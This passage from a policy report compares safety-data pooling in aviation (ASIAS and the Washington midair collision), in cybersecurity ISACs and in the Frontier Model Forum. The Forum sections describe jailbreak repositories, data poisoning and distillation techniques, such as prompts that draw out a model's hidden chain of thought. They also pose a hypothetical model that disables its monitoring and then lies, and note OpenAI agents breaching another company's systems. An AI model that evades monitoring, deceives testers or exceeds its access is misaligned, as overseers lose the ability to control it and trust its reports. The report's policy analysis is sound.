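Another obstacle was that nobody had defined "too close". The radar data show 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, but only about two a month within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. After the crash, ASIAS gave investigators the first estimates, but later ones conflicted with them, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The NTSB had to form a special group to establish what data existed and who had used them.

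PSA Airlines did roughly what a conscientious ASIAS member should do. It contributed data and reviewed the pooled results every month, though these took three to six months to appear. It had no access to the radar measurements. Neither PSA nor the pilots' and controllers' unions, which helped to review voluntary reports, identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.

### A warning that the FAA turned down

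Controllers in the airport's tower found the danger anyway. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, they formed a working group on helicopter traffic. Former members testified that the group proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. The NTSB could find no record of the proposal or of any reply.

In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, using ARIA's reports to choose three "hotspots" to print on the helicopter chart as a caution to pilots. One was the place where the two aircraft later collided. The FAA left all three off because its chart specification reserved the term for hazards on the ground. The Sun Malaysia, citing an NTSB disclosure, reports that the FAA rejected the group's ideas as "too political". The FAA's own rules also required a review of the chart every year, but it could not produce evidence of one.

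Spotting 85 reports among 16,000 was hard without hindsight, but that only partly excuses missing the danger, because the controllers had already identified the right place and told the FAA. Of the three kinds of failure, the failure to act seems the most serious. Better analysis might still have helped, since a monthly count of close passes would have been harder to dismiss than a local committee's worries.

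The first causes the NTSB listed were the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and its failure to act on the warnings. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. The collision is therefore poor evidence that a regulator would do better than a voluntary pool, because the FAA held the radar data without needing any airline's consent and had the authority to move the route. The FAA was also being asked to admit a fault in its own airspace, unlike a regulator judging someone else's product.

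Secrecy also did some harm. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Even the NTSB received only summaries of ASIAS's confidential data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only about specific US airline accidents, and it needs the consent of ASIAS's executive board to obtain or publish the data.

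### Changes since the collision

The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts in March 2025, and later deleted the whole route. *Flying* reports that the agency also reduced the airport's arrival rate and increased staffing in the tower. The FAA issued an interim rule with further restrictions in January 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

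More important for pooling, the FAA has started using the neglected data. In April 2025 it published a study that combined PDARS radar data with collision alerts and near-miss reports to examine helicopter routes at other airports. That November it finished an audit of every US helicopter chart and set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the corrections. It also announced a single agency-wide safety management system to replace the separate ones in its branches.

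The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of where such encounters happen. Airlines, helicopter operators and outside researchers could then look for hazards like the one on Route 4 without joining ASIAS. Radar records aircraft positions without anyone having to report a mistake, so publishing radar data should discourage voluntary reporting less than publishing the reports themselves would.

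The NTSB also recommended that the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in a near miss or a resolution advisory, because information about these events is lost with delay. Analysts who studied 366 resolution advisories recorded near the airport over two years could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases, 56 of which involved helicopters. The NTSB has also asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and the inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic facilities share safety data with outsiders.

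The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to adopt its recommendations. In 2008 it urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, and in 2021 it made similar recommendations for air tours and charter flights. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. At the NTSB's hearing after the collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the equipment.

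## How do cybersecurity sharing centers work, and do they help their members?

An ISAC has a simpler job than ASIAS. When criminals attack one firm, the ISAC warns others in the same sector, preferably before they are attacked too. Many ISACs depend on members' fees, so they are closer than ASIAS to a pool that competitors fund themselves. The first opened in 1999, but few researchers have measured whether members suffer fewer or smaller losses than other firms. Most of the evidence is about the information shared, including who contributes it, how much of it is new and how quickly it arrives.

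### From a presidential directive to FS-ISAC

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 to protect critical infrastructure such as banks, power grids and telephone networks. Private companies owned most of these systems, so officials saw few of the attacks on them. The directive told officials to encourage the owners to create an information sharing and analysis center, which would collect companies' reports, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and the government. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model but left the design to the companies, which built separate centers for different sectors instead of the single one the directive described.

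Financial firms opened their sharing center, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a member-governed non-profit, and by the early 2020s it had roughly 5,000 members in more than 70 countries. Fees rise with a firm's size, and in the 2010s they ranged from a few hundred dollars a year for a small bank to about $50,000 for the top tier. Large banks therefore carry much of the cost of warning small ones, but they also learn of techniques that criminals have tried on small banks first. Paying members can read every alert without sharing any information of their own.

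Government money and pressure helped, as they did in aviation. The US Treasury bought $2 million of services from FS-ISAC in 2003 so that it could reach more of the sector, and in 2014 the federal banking regulators jointly recommended that institutions of all sizes join. A bank may find it hard to ignore advice from its examiners. FS-ISAC still keeps some distance from regulators, and in 2018 it set up a separate forum for central banks and supervisors.

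### What happens to a report

Suppose an employee at a bank opens an email that looks like a supplier's invoice, and the attachment tries to install malicious software. The bank's security staff record the sender's address, the website the software tried to contact, and a "hash", a short string of characters that identifies exact copies of the file. Security staff call these clues indicators, and another bank can use them to block the attack without knowing anything else about it.

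The bank submits the indicators to FS-ISAC through a secure website, under its own name or anonymously. Analysts at the center remove details that would identify the bank or its customers. They check whether the threat looks genuine, compare it with other reports, rate its severity and add advice. Members then receive an alert, and many load the indicators directly into software that blocks the website or the file. If other banks find the same email in their systems, their reports may show that one criminal group is attacking one bank after another.

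De-identification does less harm in cybersecurity than in aviation, because members can block a malicious website just as easily without knowing which bank found it.

The sender also attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who else may see the report. British officials devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it.

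| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals in the original exchange |
| AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same staff, and clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels depend mainly on trust. A member who forwards a RED warning breaks the group's rules and will probably be told less in future, but may not have broken any law. The limits on forwarding make cautious firms more willing to share, but they also mean that a small company outside the group may never see an AMBER warning of an attack it is about to face.

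In September 2012, attackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic to knock them offline. FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high", and the banks attacked first passed technical details to the others. Conditions were good for sharing because the attackers moved from bank to bank and reused their methods. The attacks still disrupted banks' websites well into 2013, and nobody has shown how much worse they would have been without the warnings.

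### Why firms share attacks more readily than faults

A bank that reports a fraudulent email admits nothing about itself, because the email came from an outsider who is probably targeting its competitors too. But a manufacturer that reports a fault in its own product gives rivals an argument to use in selling theirs and gives injured customers evidence for a lawsuit. Removing the manufacturer's name may not help, because other firms often need to know which product failed, and they can guess from that who made it.

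A successful attack reveals that the victim's defences were weak, so firms have more reason to report attacks they blocked than ones that got through, although successful attacks are usually more informative. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the government judged that it needed compulsory reports to understand attacks across the country more fully. The law did not replace voluntary sharing, which can warn firms before an attack reaches them.

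AI developers hold information about both outside attacks and their own models' failures. If a user finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, the developers face a common attacker and have a motive to warn each other. The ISACs' experience is a reasonable guide to such cases. It is a poor guide to cases where a developer finds that its own model deceives its testers, because there is no outside attacker to blame.

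### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

Companies' lawyers long worried that exchanging information with competitors might break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They reasoned that information about threats is usually technical and reveals little about prices, costs or business plans, which competitors would need to know to collude. The statement explains how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but it does not bind the courts or stop a private company from suing.

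The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, went further. It covers sharing between private firms as well as with the government, and addresses several fears that deter companies from sharing.

| What a company may fear | What the Act provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Protection from liability | The company must follow the Act's procedures, including removal of unrelated personal information |
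| An antitrust case | Competitors may exchange threat indicators, defensive measures and help against threats | Fixing prices, dividing markets, boycotts, and exchanging prices, customer lists or competitive plans remain illegal |
| Publication | Exemption from federal and state disclosure laws | The exemption covers what the company shares, not everything it knows about the attack |
| Punishment by a regulator | Regulators may not use the shared information to take action against a company's lawful activities | They may use it when they write rules on cyber threats |

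The antitrust provision exempts only the exchange of certain kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose, not everything an ISAC's members discuss. The Act's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so a firm may share a weakness in its own product under the Act's protection. This removes a legal obstacle, but the Act leaves all sharing voluntary, so it gives the firm no new reason to disclose the weakness.

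The definitions also predate modern AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, thinks the definitions already cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains an AI model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

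### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it for only months at a time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again, for a few days |
| February 2026 | Congress extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moves the expiry date to 11 December |
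| 8 December 2026 | House lawmakers introduce a bill that would move it to 19 March 2027 |

Going by the dates, the information-sharing law has lapsed twice, though *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to a "handful" of lapses. Most of Congress and the Trump administration support a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked one because he wants it to limit government contacts with social media companies. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill contained one.

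The first lapse lasted six weeks and looks like a natural experiment. If firms share mainly because the Act protects them, sharing should have dropped. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that it might, and the Congressional Research Service later wrote that the exchange of threat information between companies might collapse without the Act. Two months before the Act expired, Daniel argued in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025) that failing to renew it would seriously damage cybersecurity. By October 2026, however, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting.

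Daniel's remark carries some weight because it weakens his own argument for renewal. But his members already share information routinely, and they had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protection. Congress did so retroactively, according to Jacqueline Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein. Firms that kept sharing during the lapse therefore lost little. The 2014 antitrust statement also did not expire with the Act. The lapses suggest that established groups can survive a short gap in legal protection, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if Congress abandoned the Act permanently.

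Some members still want legal protection. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a forum where companies and officials can discuss threats to infrastructure, replacing one it had closed 15 months earlier. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the new forum lacks the old one's liability protection. Health-ISAC's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, said the government must deal with the legal risks.

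### The federal automated exchange

The 2015 Act also required DHS to build a way to receive threat information from companies. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs this system, called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment. Indicators then travel between machines automatically. Joining is free, and the participants include companies, government bodies and ISACs, which can pass the indicators on to their members.

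The DHS inspector general has audited the exchange repeatedly. The 2024 audit found that participation had fallen by more than half in two years and the number of indicators by 93%. The inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) extends the figures to 2024.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
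|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Single contributors explain the large swings in the last column. One federal body had supplied about nine million indicators, and the total collapsed when it stopped in 2022. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a cybersecurity company that joined that March and added more than four million indicators to each of the exchange's two main collections. It supplied 89% of one and 83% of the other, so the exchange was by then mainly distributing one company's data. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

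The loss of participants is harder to explain. The Record reports that the inspector general partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Poor content may also have driven participants away. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information even while participation was growing. Members have to spend staff time on even a free service, and a long list of suspicious addresses with little explanation may not be worth that time.

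The auditors contacted 135 participants, but only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those they interviewed called the exchange useful, but satisfied users are probably more likely to answer. CISA told the auditors that the exchange costs about $1 million a month to run. With 105 participants, that is roughly $114,000 a year for each, though counting the ISAC members who receive the indicators second-hand would lower the figure.

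CISA runs the exchange but, unlike the FDA, cannot make anyone contribute to it, so public ownership alone does not produce the advantages of pooling by a regulator.

### Is the shared information new, fast and useful?

Academic studies of threat data give a better idea of what pooling can add. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap between the two, or between either vendor and four large free sources. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%.

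Such low overlap is an argument for pooling, since each source has seen things that the others missed. It also suggests that every source misses a great deal. Suppose 4% of the indicators in one feed appear in another. If the vendors search independently and every indicator is equally easy to find, the second feed must contain about 4% of everything there is to find. Combining n feeds of this kind would cover a share of

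1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

Two feeds would cover about 8% of attacks, ten would cover 34%, and it would take 17 to reach half. Real coverage is probably higher, because vendors with customers in different countries or industries look in different places and so overlap less. But a small pool that adds a few members will still miss most attacks.

Speed is a bigger problem. When an indicator did appear in both vendors' feeds, the second vendor listed it about a month after the first, on average. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that an average phishing campaign, which lures people to a fake website, takes only 21 hours from its first victim to its last. A warning a month later may help investigators identify the attackers, who sometimes reuse equipment, but it protects nobody from that campaign. In aviation, by contrast, a dangerous approach to a runway stays dangerous until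 someone changes it, so a delay of a few months can be tolerable.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These professionals worried less about missing threats than the researchers had expected. They mainly wanted a few relevant, well-explained warnings that saved their analysts' time. This may be why banks pay for FS-ISAC, whose staff check and explain reports, while organisations have left a free exchange that sends out millions of indicators.

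However, checking reports can exclude useful ones. In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious websites for anyone to block. To keep innocent websites off the list, the coalition ran each submission through VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security products. This kept false alarms low, but it also excluded many reported websites that existing products did not yet recognise, which were the most useful ones to share.

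The coalition mostly repackaged what the security industry already knew. Existing systems for detecting abuse had already identified 58% of the websites on its list when the coalition added them. The members added more value on websites related to COVID-19, only 25% of which had already been identified, but these made up just 1.4% to 3.6% of the list. A group of this kind seems to do best when it concentrates on a threat that its members understand better than general security firms do, which is a point in favour of centers for single sectors.

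Neither study examined an ISAC or measured whether members suffered fewer break-ins. A direct test would compare firms that joined with similar firms that did not, and would have to account for the likelihood that firms that join already take security more seriously.

### What happens when members must pay

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. For most of its history, the federal government paid for much of its work and membership was free. By 2025 more than 18,000 organisations had joined. Members received alerts, help after attacks and some security services that small towns could hardly have afforded.

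CISA cut part of the center's funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the center on 30 September, the day the 2015 Act expired. The Center for Internet Security then began charging for membership, with fees based on a government's size. DHS also barred state and local governments from spending their 2025 cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. A sister center for election offices had already closed after the federal government stopped its funding earlier in the year.

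The small governments that most need outside help are the most likely to leave. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. A town that leaves no longer receives warnings or shares its own reports with the other members.

The importance of the second loss depends on how many members leave. Suppose a new attack hits one local government in 1,000 during its first week, and analysts need three cases to recognise it. A center with 18,000 members should expect 18 cases and is almost certain to detect the attack. With 5,000 members it should expect five cases, which gives it an 88% chance of seeing at least three. With 1,000 members it should expect one case, and the chance drops to 8%. A large center can therefore lose most of its members and still be likely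 to detect a new attack, provided that those who leave resemble those who stay. Towns outside the center would be in trouble long before its ability to detect attacks failed.

FS-ISAC shows that members will pay for a center when they are rich and bear the losses from attacks themselves. A town government that can barely afford a security employee benefits as much from a warning but has far less to spend on it. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security began a pilot with OpenAI that uses AI to help state and local governments find and rank weaknesses in their systems. The pilot may help their small staffs do more, but it does not replace the lost funding.

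### Plans for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI-related security threats across all critical sectors. The plan gave the job to DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to warn each other and the government about threats such as sophisticated phishing, malware that acts on its own, and vulnerabilities in AI models.

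Existing centers saw less need for a separate AI center. The information technology sector's center, IT-ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use the ISACs it already had. IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new center, but its argument is reasonable. A bank facing an AI-written phishing email needs the same warning as for any other phishing email, and it already belongs to FS-ISAC. Vulnerabilities in AI models are a better reason for a new center, since the companies that build the models are the ones that can fix them.

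In October 2025 an association of sharing organisations, based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, launched its own body called AI-ISAC. The government's version was still being planned. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports him saying that the government did not want to duplicate what private companies might already have.

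Officials moved faster on a narrower project, Gold Eagle, which the administration opened in July 2026. It is a clearinghouse where AI developers, software providers and operators of essential services share software vulnerabilities discovered by advanced AI systems. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury, with support from CISA and other agencies. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, such as a hospital's or a bank's, so a developer that discovered dangerous behaviour in its own model would have no obvious reason to report it there.

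The AI-ISAC's place in these arrangements has become less clear since then. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI security with infrastructure operators and AI firms. CISA, which was supposed to help set up the AI-ISAC and has the closest ties to many of those operators, has been absent from the public plans. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could stumble without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to a Reuters story relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

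## What do AI developers share through the Frontier Model Forum?

Six large AI developers were already sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum while the US government was still planning an AI-ISAC. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain dangers in their most advanced models. Members' fees fund the Forum and no government agency helps govern it, so it is a purer example than ASIAS of competitors pooling information. It is also harder to judge, because nearly all the public evidence about this sharing comes from the Forum itself.

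### A small body run by its members

The Forum is a non-profit registered under the section of US tax law that covers trade associations, and it has a policy against lobbying. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This revenue has to pay for staff and publications as well as information sharing, and it would fund the federal government's automated exchange of cyber threat information for about three months.

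The Forum's board has one representative from each member. Four of the six people listed in the report held jobs in policy or public affairs. ASIAS gave seats to the regulator and the labour unions, who could object if airlines steered its analysts away from an awkward subject. The Forum's board has no one who could play that role.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of work on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This is a fairly low bar, since a developer six months behind the leaders could meet it.

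### Three categories of information

The Forum's staff spent about a year working out the agreement with the members' experts and lawyers. In the meantime, they tried the easier task of briefing researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Because these findings were already public, the briefings tested whether the right people would listen but not whether firms would share secrets.

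The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what the agreement covers.

| Category | Definition | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical indicators |
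| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; model autonomy |

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. A developer that discovers poisoned web pages can warn others who may have collected the same pages. Information in the threats category is similar to what banks exchange through FS-ISAC and includes the same kind of indicators.

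No ISAC has an obvious equivalent of the third category. Suppose a developer finds that its next model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus. Its rivals' models may be a few months from the same capability, so a warning would give them time to prepare safeguards. But the warning would also reveal what an unreleased product can do, so this is probably the hardest kind of information for a firm to share.

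The agreement focuses on threats to national security and public safety, especially weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It probably does not cover a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm, although the FDA pooled antidepressant trials to investigate that sort of harm.

### What members may do with it

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use the information they receive for nine purposes, which it ties to safety or security. Members may detect threats, plan for incidents, evaluate models, strengthen safeguards, monitor for misuse and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use the information in safety research, internal safety policies and training that makes a model safer. For example, a developer could turn a rival's list of jailbreaks into synthetic data that trains its own model to refuse them.

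The list is meant to stop a firm from using a safety warning to build a better product. That restriction is easy to enforce for a file of jailbreaks but hard to enforce for a fact, because engineers who learn that a rival's model has become very good at finding software flaws can't forget that the goal is within reach when they return to other work. The Forum's descriptions of the agreement mention no audit of how members use information and no penalty for misusing it.

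Only member firms may receive the information, so a smaller developer outside the Forum whose model has the same weakness will not learn of it this way. Similarly, a company outside an ISAC may never see an AMBER warning.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But its executive director told a House subcommittee that firms need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow them to share (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He also called the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests that a company could belong to the Forum without signing it, although all six members have signed.

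### The results that the Forum reports

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is useful to share because another developer can run the whole collection against its own model and see which jailbreaks work.

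The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. A typical example is a question about how a toxin damages cells. The Forum has produced datasets for testing whether models follow the guidance.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum went slightly further and said the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. An example, such as a jailbreak that one member reported and three others then blocked, would have been more convincing and would have given attackers little help once the flaw was fixed.

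The plans are also rather general. In February the Forum intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up channels to governments where needed. It also wanted to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other developers and exploring what it could share with governments. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, according to Meserole, who advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones.

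Later in 2026 the Forum released something that outsiders can examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Without one, a firm may classify a jailbreak as serious because it defeats every safeguard, while another firm calls the same jailbreak trivial because the model's answers tell an attacker nothing new. The framework scores these considerations separately:

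- how much capability the attacker gains
- how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak opens up
- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone else could discover it

Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework in July, which it developed with partners in Glasswing, its programme that gives trusted security teams early access to powerful models. A shared scale would make firms' reports comparable, as the FDA's common categories did for drug trials. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework covers only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, so reports about biological weapons or autonomous behaviour still lack a public scale of this kind.

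### The exchange about distillation

The best outside evidence that members use the channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers distilling someone else's model without permission, usually in breach of the terms of service.

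Suppose a company wants to make its model better at mathematics. It opens many accounts with a leading developer, submits thousands of difficult problems to the developer's model and saves the answers. The answers are more useful if they include the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Leading developers usually hide the full chain, so the company designs prompts that get the developer's model to write out its steps. It can also submit reasoning for correction, or ask the developer's model to grade an answer and explain the grade. The company then trains its own model on everything it has collected.

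In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's report of such activity, the most detailed made public. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges to over 24,000 accounts used by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A busy programmer could reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account without any bad intent, and all the techniques the Forum describes also have innocent uses. A developer therefore has to find links between accounts that look ordinary individually.

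Pooling helps if a distiller buys accounts from three developers through the same reseller. The first developer to trace the reseller can pass on its name, and the other two can then check their own customers without repeating the investigation.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The report did not list Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as participants.

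The Forum treats distillation as a safety problem because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole added that when a developer releases such a copy openly, anyone can misuse it. This is a reasonable argument, but the three companies also stand to lose customers to cheaper copies, so they would have good reason to cooperate even if the copies were safe. As with the attacks on US banks in 2012, they face a common outsider and reveal little about themselves when they report it. The exchange shows that the channel works when members' safety concerns and commercial interests agree, but it provides very little evidence of what members do when the two conflict.

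*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, argues that the industry's defences against distillation are necessary but not enough, and that the government should intervene. Developers can close accounts, but they cannot punish a foreign company that opens new ones.

### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a member is supposed to report a danger, whether it may withhold details, or what happens if it repeatedly takes information and offers none. The word "voluntary" suggests that a member may stay silent.

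The Forum has also given no figures on how many reports members shared, how serious they were or how many came from each firm. It has not said whether a member ever refused a request for information, or how many reports led to a fix. Its February announcement would be accurate whether members had exchanged hundreds of important findings or just one modest file each.

Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Forum depends on one or two members as heavily as the federal exchange of cyber threats came to depend on one company. ASIAS also keeps its records confidential, but it has published how many flights and reports it holds, and government auditors have examined it twice.

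Some of this secrecy is sensible. A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and a description of how a developer recognises distillation would help distillers avoid detection. But publishing an annual count of reports in each category, with the share that led to a change, would not reveal the jailbreaks or the detection methods.

### Who is outside

The Forum's publicly announced membership has not changed since Amazon and Meta joined. Its *Publications* page, which lists news up to February 2026 and issue briefs up to July, shows no company joining or leaving after them, and Meserole named the same six members in June. The release about the jailbreak framework quotes executives from every member except Meta, but it does not mention any departure, and a missing quotation is weak evidence of one.

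Several important developers are not members of the Forum. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Four of them belong to the Forum, but xAI and Nvidia do not. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are also outside it. They are difficult to bring in because members regard them as the source of a threat, even though their models may share weaknesses with American ones and their engineers may have found some of those weaknesses first.

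These gaps make the pool less likely to reveal a shared fault, as in the earlier worked example when two of the five firms stayed out. The actual loss depends on how much the missing developers' models are used and how similar they are to the members' models.

Other groups have formed around the Forum. In July 2026, more than 30 companies joined an Nvidia-led security alliance that did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs said those three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes their plan for a separate standards body. A warning shared only within one of these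 groups may not reach a developer in another.

### Attacks by others, or a developer's own failures?

Suppose a developer's new model disables its monitoring software during internal testing and then gives a false account of what it did, even though nobody had attacked or misused the model. Other developers would want to know, because they train their models in similar ways and might see the same behaviour.

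The agreement's wording is broad enough to cover a model's tendency to deceive testers. This is a weakness that may compromise the model's safety and intended functioning, so it could count as a vulnerability. The agreement also lists model autonomy among the capabilities of concern. The Frontier Model Forum includes loss of control among the risks that call for better information sharing, and for near misses it prefers voluntary sharing to compulsory reports.

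But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all things that people do to a model: jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and "other attempts to bypass model safeguards". "Model autonomy" describes what a model can do, so a developer could report that a model can work for days without supervision but leave out that it ignored an instruction to stop. The results announced in February do not mention misbehaviour in testing.

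The agreement therefore seems to allow members to share their own failures but does not seem to encourage it much. In practice they may share more, since engineers who meet regularly to discuss jailbreaks may also talk about stranger problems. The Forum's two progress reports came out before OpenAI's agents breached another company's systems in July 2026, so they cannot show whether members used the channel after that incident.

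### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also learn about a rival's failures by testing its models themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results on 27 August. These tests were separate from the Forum's agreement and depended much less on what either company chose to report about itself.

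OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Its researchers used the public interface available to any paying developer. Each company also switched off some of the external filters around its models, which an outsider could not have done without the owner's cooperation. Those filters would otherwise have blocked many of the test questions.

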